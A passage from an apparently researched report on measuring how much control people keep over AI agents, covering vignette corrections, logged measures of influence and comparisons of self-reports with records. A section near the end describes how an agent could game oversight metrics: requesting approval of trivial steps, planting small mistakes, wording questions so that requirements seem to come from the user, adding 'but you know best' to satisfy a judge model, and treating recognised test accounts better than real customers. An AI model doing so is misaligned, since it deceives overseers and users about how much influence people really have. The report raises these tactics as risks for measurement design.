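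They nearly broke vignette equivalence themselves when they considered a health question about a person who can run 20 kilometres. In some early interviews in sub-Saharan Africa, people thought anyone who would think of running that far must be peculiar, and so less healthy than someone who could run only five kilometres.

*Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, argues that it usually helps even when the assumptions fail somewhat. Let *s* be the error that a person's standards introduce into her self-rating, and *v* the error they introduce into her vignette ratings. The correction removes *v*, so

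corrected rating = true level + (s − v)

According to the guide, *s* and *v* should be similar because the same person gives both ratings, so their difference should be small. If *s* is 10 and *v* is 8, the correction reduces an error of 10 to 2. The correction increases the error when *v* has the opposite sign to *s* or is more than twice as large. The guide's example is the comedian Rodney Dangerfield, who complained that he never got any respect. If he ranked himself below everybody in the vignettes purely because of an inferiority complex, the correction would treat that ranking as accurate.

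Testing response consistency requires an objective measure of the behaviour people are rating. If researchers know how much a person drinks, they can work out his thresholds for calling his own drinking "moderate" and check whether he applies the same ones to a drinker in a vignette. Van Soest, Delaney and colleagues (2011), in *Validating the use of anchoring vignettes*, did this with students in Ireland. The data favoured a model in which students used the same thresholds for themselves and for the vignettes, and correcting for differences in thresholds brought their descriptions of their drinking closer to the objective measure.

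Other tests have found less support for the two assumptions, response consistency and vignette equivalence. Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and O'Donnell (2011), in *Slipping Anchor?*, rejected both for older English people's ratings of their physical and mental functioning, although a less demanding test did not reject response consistency for mental functioning. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* found that both assumptions failed in comparisons between eight African and Asian countries, among people over 50. Within countries, vignette equivalence held mainly in the African ones. *Testing the specification of parametric models by using anchoring vignettes* reports that the standard statistical model failed its test in all six areas of health examined.

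These tests concern health, where objective measures exist. The polling firm Morning Consult tried the vignettes on politics, repeating the design of King and colleagues in the United States, India and Germany. It hoped to use them to correct its daily surveys in more than forty countries. Morning Consult's *Comparing Public Opinion Data Across Countries* (2023) reports that respondents did not rank the vignettes as the method requires, and that the model overcorrected so badly that some answer categories were left empty. The firm decided that the method's assumptions were no easier to defend than a comparison of the raw answers, and dropped the method. It had wanted to correct an entire questionnaire with a handful of vignettes, which is more than King and colleagues claimed they could do, but the ranking problem arose before that wider use.

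Respondents in China may also have been careful about what they told an interviewer. The University of Southern California's Dornsife college summarises research suggesting that members of ethnic minorities in China hide their views of the government more than Han Chinese do when an interviewer asks directly. If cautious respondents in 2002 exaggerated only their own say, the true gap between China and Mexico was larger than the corrected one. If they were more willing to report having little say themselves than to agree that the government ignores Moses, the correction made the gap too large.

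### Lower standards after fast growth

People in authoritarian countries tend to rate their governments more favourably than people in democracies do. Researchers have attributed this to fear, propaganda and good government performance. *Do people in authoritarian countries have lower standards when evaluating their governments?* (Zhou, 2024) used vignettes to test whether people there also apply lower standards. In an online survey in China, Vietnam, Russia, Mexico and the United States, people under authoritarian governments judged more leniently when they rated how much they trusted their government and how well it responded to citizens.

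To find out why, Zhou compared Beijing with Taipei, which share a language and much of their culture but not a political system, and looked at Taiwan's economic history. He concluded that fast economic growth, rather than authoritarian rule, was the likely cause of the low standards. This evidence is too limited to establish the cause, but if Zhou is right, standards can change within a country as its economic growth speeds up or slows down.

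In the argument about gradual disempowerment, people may grow richer while losing influence over the state. If people who have seen rapid improvement also rate their governments more generously, ratings of government responsiveness could hold steady or rise even as governments stopped responding. Fear of AI could lower the ratings instead, as in the British experiment with imagined governments.

People within a country use scales differently too. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* (2016) draws on three surveys in Qatar, whose citizens are unusually uniform. Age, sex, education and social class still affected how they used the scale, including for questions about their say in politics. Adding two or three vignettes about patients to Pew's survey about medicine could have helped explain the differences it found between ethnic groups.

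### When one person's standards change

Health researchers have studied how a person's standards change, which they call response shift, because patients rate their quality of life before and after treatment. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* (Topp, Heesen and colleagues, 2020) describes three forms of response shift, and the woman with the wedding trip could go through all of them. She might recalibrate, and give an agent that asks her one question the rating she used to give only when she chose the hotel herself. She might reprioritise, and weigh the price more heavily than the street. Or she might reconceptualise, and take "control" to mean that she can switch the agent off.

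Vignettes are best at detecting recalibration. If a respondent rates an unchanged vignette higher than she did three years ago, her standard has probably fallen. If she rates the vignette as before but herself higher, her sense of her own situation has changed, perhaps because she no longer wants small hotels. Reconceptualisation, a change in what she means by "control", is harder to detect because she might apply the new meaning to the vignette too.

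Topp and colleagues tried this on 100 patients with multiple sclerosis or psoriasis, whose doctors expected their health to change. The patients rated 16 vignettes, and 93 of them rated the same vignettes again three to six months later. Agreement between the two sets of ratings was low, reaching at most 0.55 for any vignette and falling below 0.40 for nine of them, where 1 means perfect agreement. Yet for 13 of the 16 vignettes, the average rating did not reliably rise or fall. The patients also explained their reasoning aloud, but the researchers could not tell from the recordings whether anyone's way of judging had changed. They concluded that vignettes may be unsuitable for detecting response shift, at least in such patients and with that questionnaire.

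This makes it harder to correct one person's answers over time. It is a smaller problem for a national survey, which would need only the averages to be stable, as they were here. Changes in no particular direction mostly cancel out across a thousand people. The study can't show whether the averages would have moved if people's standards had really changed. A few months may have been too short for such a change, and AI assistants could change people's standards over many years.

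Pollsters who don't use vignettes have to assume that people's standards stay the same. Morning Consult, for example, says that differences in scale use between countries are largely stable over time, and it compares changes within each country instead of levels. That may be reasonable for opinions about brands from one month to the next. But whether standards stay the same is itself in question for control over tasks that people are handing to machines.

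### Vignettes for people who delegate

No survey in this literature has used vignettes about AI agents, but they are easy to draft. King and colleagues gave everyone in their vignettes the same problem, so that only the amount of say varied. Four vignettes about the weekly food shopping could do the same. Respondents would answer "How much say do you have over what your AI agent buys for you?" and then the same question about each invented person.

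| Invented person | Situation |
|---|---|
| Omar | He writes the shopping list himself, and the agent orders exactly what is on it |
| Lena | She sets a budget and tells the agent which meals she likes. She checks one order in four, and the agent keeps to her corrections |
| Peter | He reads the agent's plan every week and asks for changes. About half of them appear in the delivery |
| Noor | She has never told the agent what she likes. She approves its plan every week without reading it |

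The order looks obvious except for Noor's place in it. She could open the plan at any time and change it, whereas Peter tries and often fails. Respondents who take "say" to mean what a person could change may rank her above him, and those who take it to mean what a person does change will rank her last. People who had a slider for their social media feed but never touched it seem to have split over the same distinction. If heavy users of agents lean towards one reading and everyone else towards the other, vignette equivalence fails where a survey about AI needs it. King and colleagues recommend looking for such disagreements in a pilot survey and writing separate questions, with separate vignettes, for each meaning.

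The guide recommends shuffling the vignettes and asking people about themselves first, so that the vignettes don't influence the self-rating. Lin and Lee put the vignettes first so that everyone would have the same idea of left and right in mind. Doing the same may make sense for AI agents, since many respondents will never have thought about what it means to have a say over one. But the answers would then not be comparable with older surveys that asked the question without showing vignettes first.

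The guide tentatively estimates that four vignettes may be enough, with each put to a quarter of the respondents. This would add only about as much interview time as one extra question. The approach works only if the survey also records things that predict people's thresholds, which here would probably include how long they have used AI agents.

### Vignettes that go out of date

In a long series of surveys, the vignettes will become outdated. If agents stop sending plans for approval, a new respondent may not understand what Noor is doing. King and colleagues suggest linking vignettes in a chain, as statisticians do to compare prices across periods in which people bought different things. Researchers would include both the old and new vignettes in the survey for one year, use that year's answers to place both sets on one scale, and then drop the old ones.

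Linking one set of vignettes to the next adds error each time. If each changeover introduces an independent error of 3 points on a 100-point scale, ten changeovers introduce about 9.5 points (3 × √10). A real loss of 15 points over the same period would then be hard to tell from accumulated error. Vignettes that last several years are therefore worth some effort, even if they have to describe what a person can change and leave out buttons and screens.

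A vignette can also become outdated without seeming so. Lena checks one in four of her agent's orders, which gives her a good deal of influence if the agent places one order a week. Some years later, respondents may picture an agent that makes two hundred small purchases a day, and the same check would give her much less. They will then rate her lower, and the method will wrongly treat this as a sign that they have become stricter. If their own agents have changed in the same way, their ratings of themselves will have fallen too, and the correction will remove this real loss of influence as if it were a change in standards.

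### An illusion survives the correction

In the model of reported control, a perfect vignette correction would remove the differences in thresholds and recover felt control, which would still include any assistance inflation and resignation deflation. King and colleagues' statistical model assumes that people perceive their own level correctly on average, with only random error. That is plausible for eyesight, but the moving-dot experiments are evidence against it for people whom machines help, since students felt more in control because a computer discarded their mistakes.

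Suppose one of those students rates her control over the dot at 7 out of 9. She then reads about a player whose computer ignored nearly a third of his key presses, and rates his control at 4. She has understood the vignette and used the same standard for both ratings, so the correction places her above the player, even though her computer had ignored the same share of her key presses. She knew about his ignored key presses from the vignette, but nobody had told her about her own.

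Resignation has the opposite effect. Ruth, the nurse who no longer asks for Fridays off, might read about a nurse whose requests the system mostly grants and rate that nurse as having plenty of say. She would rate her own say far lower, although the system would now grant most of her requests too.

If researchers knew from records that a respondent's situation matched the one in a vignette, the difference between her rating of the invented person and her rating of herself would show how far she misjudged her own case. Some of that difference would arise because people judge strangers more kindly or harshly than themselves. Researchers could estimate that part from respondents who knew exactly how much AI had done for them.

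## How actual control can be measured from behaviour and logs

To find out whether someone feels more or less control than she actually has, researchers need an estimate that does not depend on her impression. A logged measure estimates control from records of what people and AI systems did. These records can be detailed, since a booking agent can store every message, search and payment. But they do not show what would have happened if the person had wanted something else.

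### Changing the wish

The ideal test would change what a person wants, keep everything else the same, and see whether the outcome changes with it. For the woman with the wedding trip and her hotel, this gives

influence = P(small hotel | she wants one) − P(small hotel | she does not)

The result is 1 if the booking always follows her wish and 0 if her wish makes no difference. A booking that changed at random would also correctly score 0.

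Nobody can reset a person's wishes, but a researcher can rerun the agent. Suppose he sends it the woman's original request twenty times, and then twenty more times with "somewhere small and quiet" added. The agent books a small hotel in 10% of the original runs and 90% of the altered ones, so it responds well to the wish. The woman may still have little influence, because she has to think of mentioning it. If she would do so one time in five,

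influence = 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.16

Now suppose the agent shows her the hotel before paying, and she notices the main road and objects in half of the cases where she had said nothing. Her wish then reaches the agent in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 of cases. Her influence rises to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, three times what it was, although the agent ranks hotels exactly as before.

Reruns can't show how often the woman would speak up. Researchers could ask volunteers to play a traveller who hates noise and count how many tell the agent, but volunteers who have just read a description of the traveller's wishes will probably mention more of them than real travellers do. Reruns also need a simulated copy of the world, because hotels fill up between runs and the agent shouldn't send the same real email twenty times. None of the studies described below ran this test, and most of them analyse conversations that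 happened only once.

### Overrides, edits and approvals

The logged measures that are easiest to collect are based on clicks. An override rate is the share of an AI system's decisions that a person reverses, an edit rate is the share of its outputs that they change, and an approval rate is the share of its proposals that they accept unchanged.

No large study of agents gives these rates, but similar figures exist for a chatbot. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, used a language model to label what users mostly did with the answers in 249,834 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Users mostly took the output unchanged in 21% of the conversations with the lowest stakes and 13% of those with the highest. Reworking the output was the most common response at every level of stakes, and outright rejection was rare, at 1–2%. The figures exclude edits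 people made after copying the text out of the chat.

On the tasks with the highest stakes, such as contracts and regulatory filings, users reworked the output less than on tasks one level lower and asked for explanations more often (21% against 11%). Shao and colleagues describe this as close scrutiny before relying on the output, but elsewhere warn that it may weaken oversight where it matters most. The rates fit both descriptions, because a person can ask for an explanation either to check an answer or to feel comfortable accepting it.

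A rate also leaves out which decisions people override. Suppose that two people each review 100 bookings, that five of these go against their wishes, and that each person overrides five. One of them overrides exactly the five bad bookings. The other picks five at random. Both have an approval rate of 95%, but only one has any influence through reviewing. What separates them is

P(override | booking goes against her wishes) − P(override | booking fits them)

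This measure is 1 for the careful reviewer and, on average, 0 for the random one. The log does not show which bookings went against a person's wishes, so researchers would have to plant some that clearly do, such as a hotel over the budget, and count how many each person catches. Planted errors can test only wishes the researchers already know about.

### From handover to recovery

A single rate treats an approval as one event, although a person may hand over a task, look at part of the result, change it and later take the task back. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, propose recording the whole sequence, which they call an enacted delegation trace:

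D = ⟨scope, oversight, recovery⟩

Scope is how much of the task goes to the AI system and how central that part is to the result. Oversight is the person's checking afterwards, such as looking at the evidence, revising the output or verifying it elsewhere. Recovery is whether the person notices a problem, stops or reverses what the system did, and takes back control. To reconstruct these, the software would log each time the person assigns part of the task, opens, edits or rejects an output, or returns to working by hand.

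In the woman's case, the scope would be broad, covering the search, the choice and the payment. Oversight might consist of opening the confirmation email, and there would be nothing to record under recovery. Chiatti and colleagues insist that the three parts be read together, because someone who delegates a great deal and steps in promptly when something goes wrong may oversee the system better than someone who delegates little and never checks. They also want to record time pressure, how competent the person thinks the system is, and what is at stake, since the same sequence can mean different things when someone is in a hurry.

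Nobody has yet implemented or validated the framework. The parts of the trace are not numbers, and turning "opened the confirmation for eight seconds" into an amount of oversight would take many decisions that the framework leaves open.

The study that led to the proposal did not measure traces either. Its 56 participants from the Politecnico di Milano, most of them in computer science, answered questions about short videos and then inspected an answer that seemed to come from an AI system. After each of seven tasks, they rated their trust in the system and said what they would do on a similar task in future. Across the 392 trials, they chose to use the AI and verify its output in 58.7%, to reject its help in 29.1%, and to delegate fully in 12.2%. These are stated intentions, and people can say they would check without doing so. More than half of the people who used the spreadsheet agent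 with an editable plan accepted the plan unchanged.

The study suggests that records of behaviour are useful because people may delegate more over time while their answers to a question about trust stay the same. With each further task, the odds that participants would choose a stronger form of delegation rose by a factor of about 1.22, even at the same level of trust. Over six steps, the odds would rise by a factor of about 3.3, although the uncertainty is large and the researchers cannot tell whether the cause was learning, fatigue or growing comfort. Trust showed no such trend over the session.

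The chatbot conversations offer a rough proxy for recovery. Shao and colleagues found that something slowed the user's progress in about half of them, and that users then took steps to fix the problem in 78.7% of cases. When users corrected a factual error by the AI, the language model judged the outcome productive 76.8% of the time. That is close to measuring whether an objection makes a difference. These figures leave out people who gave up and left the chat.

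### Who introduced each requirement

CoTrace attributes the decisions within a task to the person or to the AI. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, built it from a chain of prompts to language models, which work through a conversation in four stages:

1. They split every message into single actions, such as requesting, suggesting or drafting, and label each action as shaping the goal, executing it, or neither.
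2. They extract the requirements, which are conditions that the result either meets or fails, such as "include a rest stop after lunch", and record who introduced each one.
3. They look for earlier actions that influenced each requirement and score the influence from 1 to 5.
4. They add up the scores for each speaker.

For a speaker *p*, a role ρ (shaping or executing) and a requirement *r*, the contribution is

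M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r), summed over the actions *a* of speaker *p* that have role ρ

where I(a → r) is the influence score. Suppose the agent mentions that some hotels serve breakfast and the woman replies that she wants breakfast. Her reply introduces the requirement and scores 5. The agent's remark prompted it and might score 2. The agent would then have contributed 2/7, or about 29%, of the shaping of this requirement, although she was the one who asked.

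Kim and colleagues applied the method to 638 conversations with chatbots from five companies, on programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Models did nearly all the executing and 11–26% of the goal-shaping, depending on the kind of task. People decided what the task was, but the models' share of the goal-shaping grew as the goals became more specific. Models introduced 33% of the individual requirements in writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis.

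The comparison with autonomous agents gave the opposite result. In logs of people working with agents that could act without asking, the agents introduced only 5% of requirements in writing tasks, 6% in data analysis and 18% in planning. These figures don't show that such agents leave people more influence, because the method counts only requirements that somebody states or adopts in the conversation, and its prompts exclude "one-off decisions" and methods of implementation. For example, it would miss the requirement if an agent booked the cheapest room without saying that it was choosing by price.

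A simulation in the same study fits this reading. Kim and colleagues used AI models as both the user and the assistant, and required some assistants to send a message before each action. These assistants contributed directly to 42.9% of requirements, compared with 24.5% for assistants that could act silently. The researchers suggest that announcing a plan gives the assistant a chance to propose things. That may be right, but some of the increase could come from assistants announcing decisions they would have made anyway. In another simulation, the share of requirements that came from the assistant rose from 31% to 70% when the user gave only vague hints. The assistant therefore decided more when the user said less, at least among the decisions that CoTrace can detect.

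One of the researchers checked more than 100 items at each step and judged 92–97% of them correct. Six of the nine errors in labelling influence named the wrong party, in some cases crediting the user when the assistant had worked out the concrete requirement from a broader goal. The percentages also depend on which language model does the analysis. GPT-5.2, the default, traced 37% of requirements to the assistant, while Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, traced 77% to it. When larger models scored influence on the same list of requirements, they ranked conversations by the user's share much as GPT-5.2 did, with correlations above 0.8, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any particular percentage. One person who reviewed an analysis of their own chat objected that the tool did not count the work of choosing between the options the AI had offered.

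### Who leads the conversation

The Human Agency Scale rates a conversation from 1 (the AI acts alone) through 3 (equal partnership) to 5 (the human has complete control). Shao and others developed it for an earlier study of how much involvement workers want. When Shao and colleagues applied it to the Claude conversations, a language model rated 72% of them at level 4, where the human leads and the AI assists, and 18.2% at levels 1 and 2.

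The levels varied with the task. The AI worked largely on its own in 58.7% of conversations about making presentations and 53.3% of those about converting documents, but in only 4.9% of those about personal medical guidance. The scale rates involvement, which may or may not go with influence, so these figures don't show that people have more influence over medical advice than over their slides. Someone who writes a precise brief and gets exactly the slides she described scores low because she did little after the first message. Another person may lead a conversation by asking a dozen questions about a symptom, though the AI's answers may determine what she does next.

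The rating has had little testing. For each feature, the researchers compared the model's labels with their own on ten conversations from another collection. The labels matched 56% of the time at first, and the researchers rewrote the prompts until all ten matched. Even ten matches on new conversations would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 26%, and these were the conversations they had used to tune the prompts. The sample also excludes Anthropic's agents, such as Claude Code, so the 72% describes people who are chatting and is weak evidence about people who delegate.

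### Signs that the AI shaped the wish

As the opinionated writing assistant showed, an outcome can match a person's wishes perfectly and still depend heavily on an assistant that changed those wishes. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with this risk. They call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Since a transcript rarely shows what someone values, they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. An assistant that confirms a delusion creates potential for distorted beliefs. A user creates potential for distorted judgements by asking the assistant whether she is a good person, and for distorted actions by sending her partner the messages it wrote, word for word.

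One study examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential for distorted beliefs, judgements or actions in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1,140. Severe potential for distorted judgements or actions was rarer, but occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software development.

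Sharma and colleagues compared the model's ratings with human ones and found that more than 95% were within one level of each other. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Rates for the rare categories are especially sensitive to errors. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that alone would produce a severe rate of 0.05%. The filter also lost about a tenth of the moderate and severe cases. The researchers advise against treating the rates as precise, and the differences between topics are probably more reliable than the totals.

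The model also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the assistant had drafted. It found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret sending a message have little reason to tell the chatbot.

To see whether users like such conversations, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumb up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential had an above-average share of thumbs up. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that was not theirs, partly because regret was one of the signs used to identify these conversations. When users had adopted a false belief, the share stayed above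 average, presumably because they still believed it.

A thumbs-up rates how good a conversation was, not how much control the user felt. Among the chatbot users Pyae surveyed, satisfaction and felt control were only moderately related. The finding on thumbs-up ratings still shows that people can approve of an exchange that reduced their influence, and that their opinion may change once they see the consequences.

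### Four shoppers in the log

The four people in the food-shopping vignettes show how the measures can give different results. Omar writes his own list, Lena checks one order in four, Peter asks for changes every week and gets about half of them, and Noor approves every plan without reading it.

| Shopper | Orders accepted unchanged | Delegation trace | Requirements, as CoTrace would count them |
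|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | All | Narrow scope, no checking, no recovery | Nearly all his |
| Lena | Most | Broad scope, some checking, corrections that last | Budget and meals hers, details partly the agent's |
| Peter | None | Broad scope, constant checking, recovery that works half the time | Many his |
| Noor | All | Broad scope, no checking, no recovery | None hers, and the agent's only if it states them |

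Omar and Noor have the same approval rate, although Omar decides everything and Noor decides nothing. Peter looks the most active and may seem to be in charge, but half of his requests do not appear in the result. CoTrace would credit him with those too, because it records who introduced each requirement and calculates separately whether the result meets it. In the simulations by Kim and colleagues, the finished work met 62.7% of the requirements introduced by the simulated users.

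Lena's edits would be the easiest to misread. In her first month she might correct 40% of the orders she checks, and a year later only 5%, because the agent has kept to her corrections and her influence has grown. But the edit rate would also fall for a person who had given up. A researcher could distinguish the two cases by counting how many old corrections the agent still follows, which for Lena would be nearly all.

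Someone who clicks "approve" may agree with the plan or may not be paying attention. Approving a forty-item plan after two seconds suggests inattention, but someone who knows that the agent is reliable might also approve it that quickly. Taking longer proves little, since the user may have put the phone down. If a user consents to occasional tests, a researcher could add an absurd item to her plan, such as six kilos of liver, and see whether she removes it.

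### What never enters the log

Conversation logs do not record all influence. The woman may phone the hotel and ask for a room at the back, which gives her more influence than the agent's log shows. The log may also omit the hotels the agent never showed her. A developer could store the full list of candidates and the rule that ranked them, but the log would still not name the people who designed the ranking as participants in the booking.

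The influence of defaults is harder to see in logs because a default takes effect without the traveller doing anything. If the agent books chain hotels unless told otherwise, every traveller who says nothing gets a chain hotel, and no record distinguishes those who wanted one. A company could measure the default's influence by assigning travellers different defaults at random. Suppose 85% of travellers end up in a chain hotel when chains are the default and 30% when small hotels are. If nobody deliberately does the opposite of the default, 30% would choose a chain either way, 15% would choose a small hotel either way, and the other 55% get whatever the company has set. Because the assignment is random, differences in taste between the two groups can't explain the gap.

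Some of the 55% may be like Daniel, the nurse who does not mind which hours he works, and would have spoken up if they had cared. The experiment can't separate them from people who never knew there was a choice. Asking both groups afterwards whether they would have preferred the other kind of hotel would help, though some would have grown used to what they got.

### Who holds the logs

Records detailed enough to reveal what a person wanted also reveal her private life, so the privacy protections in these studies limit what the studies can show. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single conversations, so they could not see whether a user became more dependent over months. Shao and colleagues received grouped summaries and totals, and could not check any of the labels against the conversations. CoTrace requires the full transcript, and Kim and colleagues recommend it only where users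 have consented.

The companies that sell the assistants also hold most of the data. Two of the four researchers behind the disempowerment study, including the one who ran the experiments, listed Anthropic as their affiliation, and the team used one Claude model to judge conversations with other Claude models. They published their prompts, so other companies can run the same analysis, and they reported results unfavourable to the product, including a rise in disempowerment potential during 2025 among conversations that users had rated. But outsiders cannot repeat the analysis on the same conversations. Anthropic also ran the analysis for Shao and colleagues, who are independent academics at Stanford University, after removing the fewer than 5% of conversations that broke its usage policies.

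If a regulator or a customer judged companies by one of these numbers, companies could improve the number without giving people more influence. An agent could ask for approval of trivial steps to raise the count of human decisions, or include a small mistake for users to correct. It could ask "Shall I include breakfast?" so that the breakfast requirement formally came from the user.

The disempowerment study has an example of how easily this could happen. Sharma and colleagues reviewed the model that judged whether an assistant's replies were disempowering. They found pairs of replies that gave identical advice but got different labels only because one added something like "but you know best". A company that trained its assistant to score well with this judge might teach it to add the phrase.

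Rerunning an agent with altered requests would be harder to game, because the agent would have to respond to the change. Outside researchers could do this from test accounts without seeing anyone's private conversations. An agent that recognised the test accounts could still treat them better than customers' accounts, so the accounts and requests would need to look ordinary.

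## What happens when self-reports are compared with records

Once researchers have both a person's answer about her control and a logged measure of it, they can subtract one from the other. The difference is the report gap:

report gap = reported control − logged measure

Reported control and recorded influence have to be on the same scale, here from 0 (no influence) to 1 (full influence). None of the studies below calculates the gap between the two for people whose AI agents act for them. Most compare records with reports of something close to control, such as how long people use their phones or how fast they work. Those that ask about control itself compare the answers only with someone else's opinion, or with nothing. Still, the studies show how well people know such things about themselves and what a proper comparison would have to calculate.

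### Order, level and trend

Self-reports can rank people well even when the amounts they report are far off. In a systematic review, Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) pooled studies that had both asked people how much they used digital media and recorded their use. In the most extreme of these, 45 people reported an average of 73 minutes, while the log showed 4. Yet the correlation between the answers and the log was 0.87, so people who reported more use generally had used the medium more. A researcher could have used these answers to identify the heavy users, but would have overestimated the time people spent by a factor of about 18.

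The correlation shows whether the answers put people in the right order. It stays the same if everyone overstates their control by 0.20, so it can't reveal an error in the level. The mean report gap can:

mean report gap = (1/n) × Σ (reported control − logged measure)

where the sum runs over the *n* people in the study. Overstatements and understatements cancel in this average, so researchers should also calculate the mean absolute gap, which ignores the sign of each person's gap.

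For a trend, researchers need to know whether the mean gap changes between two surveys, because

change in reported control = change in the logged measure + change in the mean report gap

A large gap that stays the same does no harm to a trend, but a small gap that grows does.

Survey answers come in categories, so the gap between reported and recorded control is less exact than it looks. If "some" covers everything from 0.40 to 0.60 and researchers score it as 0.50, a person who correctly feels that her control is 0.59 gets a gap of −0.09. It helps to ask about something the log also counts. Peter, the shopper who asks his agent for changes every week, could say how many of his last ten requests the agent carried out. Researchers could check that number against the log, although it covers only one part of his control over the shopping.

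### Time spent on a phone

Parry and colleagues pooled studies that compare reported use with logged use, mostly of phones. Across 66 comparisons from 44 studies, with about 52,000 participants in total, the average correlation between the two was 0.38, which means that logged use accounts for about 14% of the variation in people's answers. Averages were available for 49 comparisons. The reported average was within 5% of the logged one in only three of these, too high in 23 and too low in 23. Overall, people reported about 21% more use than the logs showed, but the plausible range runs from 6% too little to 54% too much, so there is no clear overall tendency to over- or underreport.

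These studies concern the amount of use, which is much simpler to measure than control because a phone can count minutes. A person's influence over a hotel booking depends on what would have happened if she had wanted something else, which she never sees. It would be surprising if people estimated their influence more accurately than their phone use, though they may not be much worse at it. According to Parry and colleagues, people find it particularly hard to recall things they do often and without much thought, such as glancing at a phone. A choice that mattered to someone may be easier to remember. But if an agent made many small purchases in the background, its user would have very little to recall.

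Parry and colleagues also looked at questionnaires about problematic use, such as excessive use, and found that scores correlated even less with the logs (0.25). The weak correlation doesn't necessarily mean the answers are wrong, since one person can worry about an hour a day while another is comfortable with five. Survey questions about control also ask people to judge their situation as well as estimate something, so that judgement may explain part of any gap between reports and records.

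The errors in self-reports do not look random, which makes them harder to correct. Parry and colleagues cite several studies in which the accuracy of people's answers depended on how much they used media, and one in which it was related to their well-being. If the same holds for AI agents, the gap between self-reports and records will change as people use agents more.

### Job control as workers and managers rate it

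Researchers compared people's reports of their control at work with an outside measure long before there were AI agents. The Whitehall II study began following British civil servants in the 1980s. The civil servants filled in a version of the Job Content Questionnaire, and 140 personnel managers rated the control and demands of the civil servants' jobs on a four-step scale. In *Work Characteristics and Personal Social Support as Determinants of Subjective Well-Being*, Stansfeld, Shipley and colleagues (2013) used both the questionnaire answers and the managers' ratings to predict the well-being of 5,182 participants about two and a half years later.

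Participants who reported high control over decisions at work later scored 1.80 points higher on well-being, on a scale from −15 to 15, than those who reported low control. When managers rated control instead, the difference was 0.60. Both figures are adjusted only for age and sex. After adjustment for employment grade, education, ethnic group and marital status as well, the difference was 1.70 for participants' ratings but only 0.13 for managers' ratings, which may therefore have mostly reflected how senior a job was. After further adjustment for health, life events and initial well-being, the differences were 0.57 and 0.07, and the 0.07 could easily be due to chance.

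These results have several possible explanations. Feeling in control may matter more for well-being than having control. Managers may know what a job description allows but not how much freedom each supervisor gives. Cheerful people may claim more control, although adjusting for initial well-being should remove much of that effect. The two sources even gave opposite results for conflicting demands at work, with participants who reported few being better off later and those whose managers reported few being worse off.

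Fujishiro and Koessler (2020) describe the two kinds of control rating in Whitehall II as moderately correlated. They also report that both predicted health outcomes about equally well, so the result for well-being does not hold for every outcome. In their own study of job control and health, they linked the answers of 7,041 American workers to a government database that scores occupations on characteristics such as the freedom to make decisions. The workers' reports of job control had a correlation of 0.35 with the scores for their occupations.

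That correlation, 0.35, is close to the one for phone use, but it should be interpreted differently. The database gives everyone in an occupation the same score, and only 18% of the variation in the workers' answers was between occupations, so the correlation could be at most about √0.18, or 0.42. Since 0.35 is close to that limit, the workers' answers agreed rather well with the database about which occupations offer more control. The comparison can't show whether two workers in the same occupation correctly reported the difference in their control.

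A study of AI agents would have the same limit. Researchers could score each agent by how well it follows instructions, give all its users that score, and check whether users of more obedient agents report more control. But the scores wouldn't show the difference between Lena, who checks some of her agent's food orders, and Noor, who approves every plan unread.

### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

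In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, programmers misjudged how AI affected their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* describes 16 programmers who listed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. METR decided at random for each task whether they could use AI tools. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took them 19% longer when they could use AI.

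METR's trial measured speed, and nobody asked the programmers how much control they had. But nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so programmers have to imagine how long it would have taken the other way. Judging one's influence over an AI agent also requires imagining what would have happened otherwise. The task times came from the programmers themselves, who noted how long each task had taken while recording their screens. Their reports of single tasks could be accurate enough for METR to use even if their comparisons were wrong.

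In February 2026, METR reported different results from a second experiment with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial were now an estimated 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster, but both estimates are uncertain enough that a slowdown is also possible. METR warned that the estimates were probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it.

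The slowdown therefore applies to certain tools and people in early 2025, and it should not be used to correct what programmers said a year later. If they had kept claiming to be 20% faster, the same claim would have gone from badly wrong to roughly right. The gap between self-reports and records also depends on what the AI can do, so researchers have to measure it again when the AI changes.

### Seeing an analysis of one's own chat

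The programmers in the METR trial gave their last estimate before they knew the results. Kim and colleagues tested how people's ratings of their own contributions change after they see an analysis of their work. Ten frequent AI users each planned a trip with a chatbot and rated, from 1 to 5, how much they and the chatbot had contributed. They rated the contributions again after seeing CoTrace's analysis of the conversation, which shows who introduced or influenced each requirement.

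| What participants rated | Average change | Average size of the change, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|
| Own part in shaping the goals | +0.2 | 1.0 |
| Chatbot's part in shaping the goals | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| Own part in carrying out the work | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| Chatbot's part in carrying out the work | +0.5 | 0.5 |

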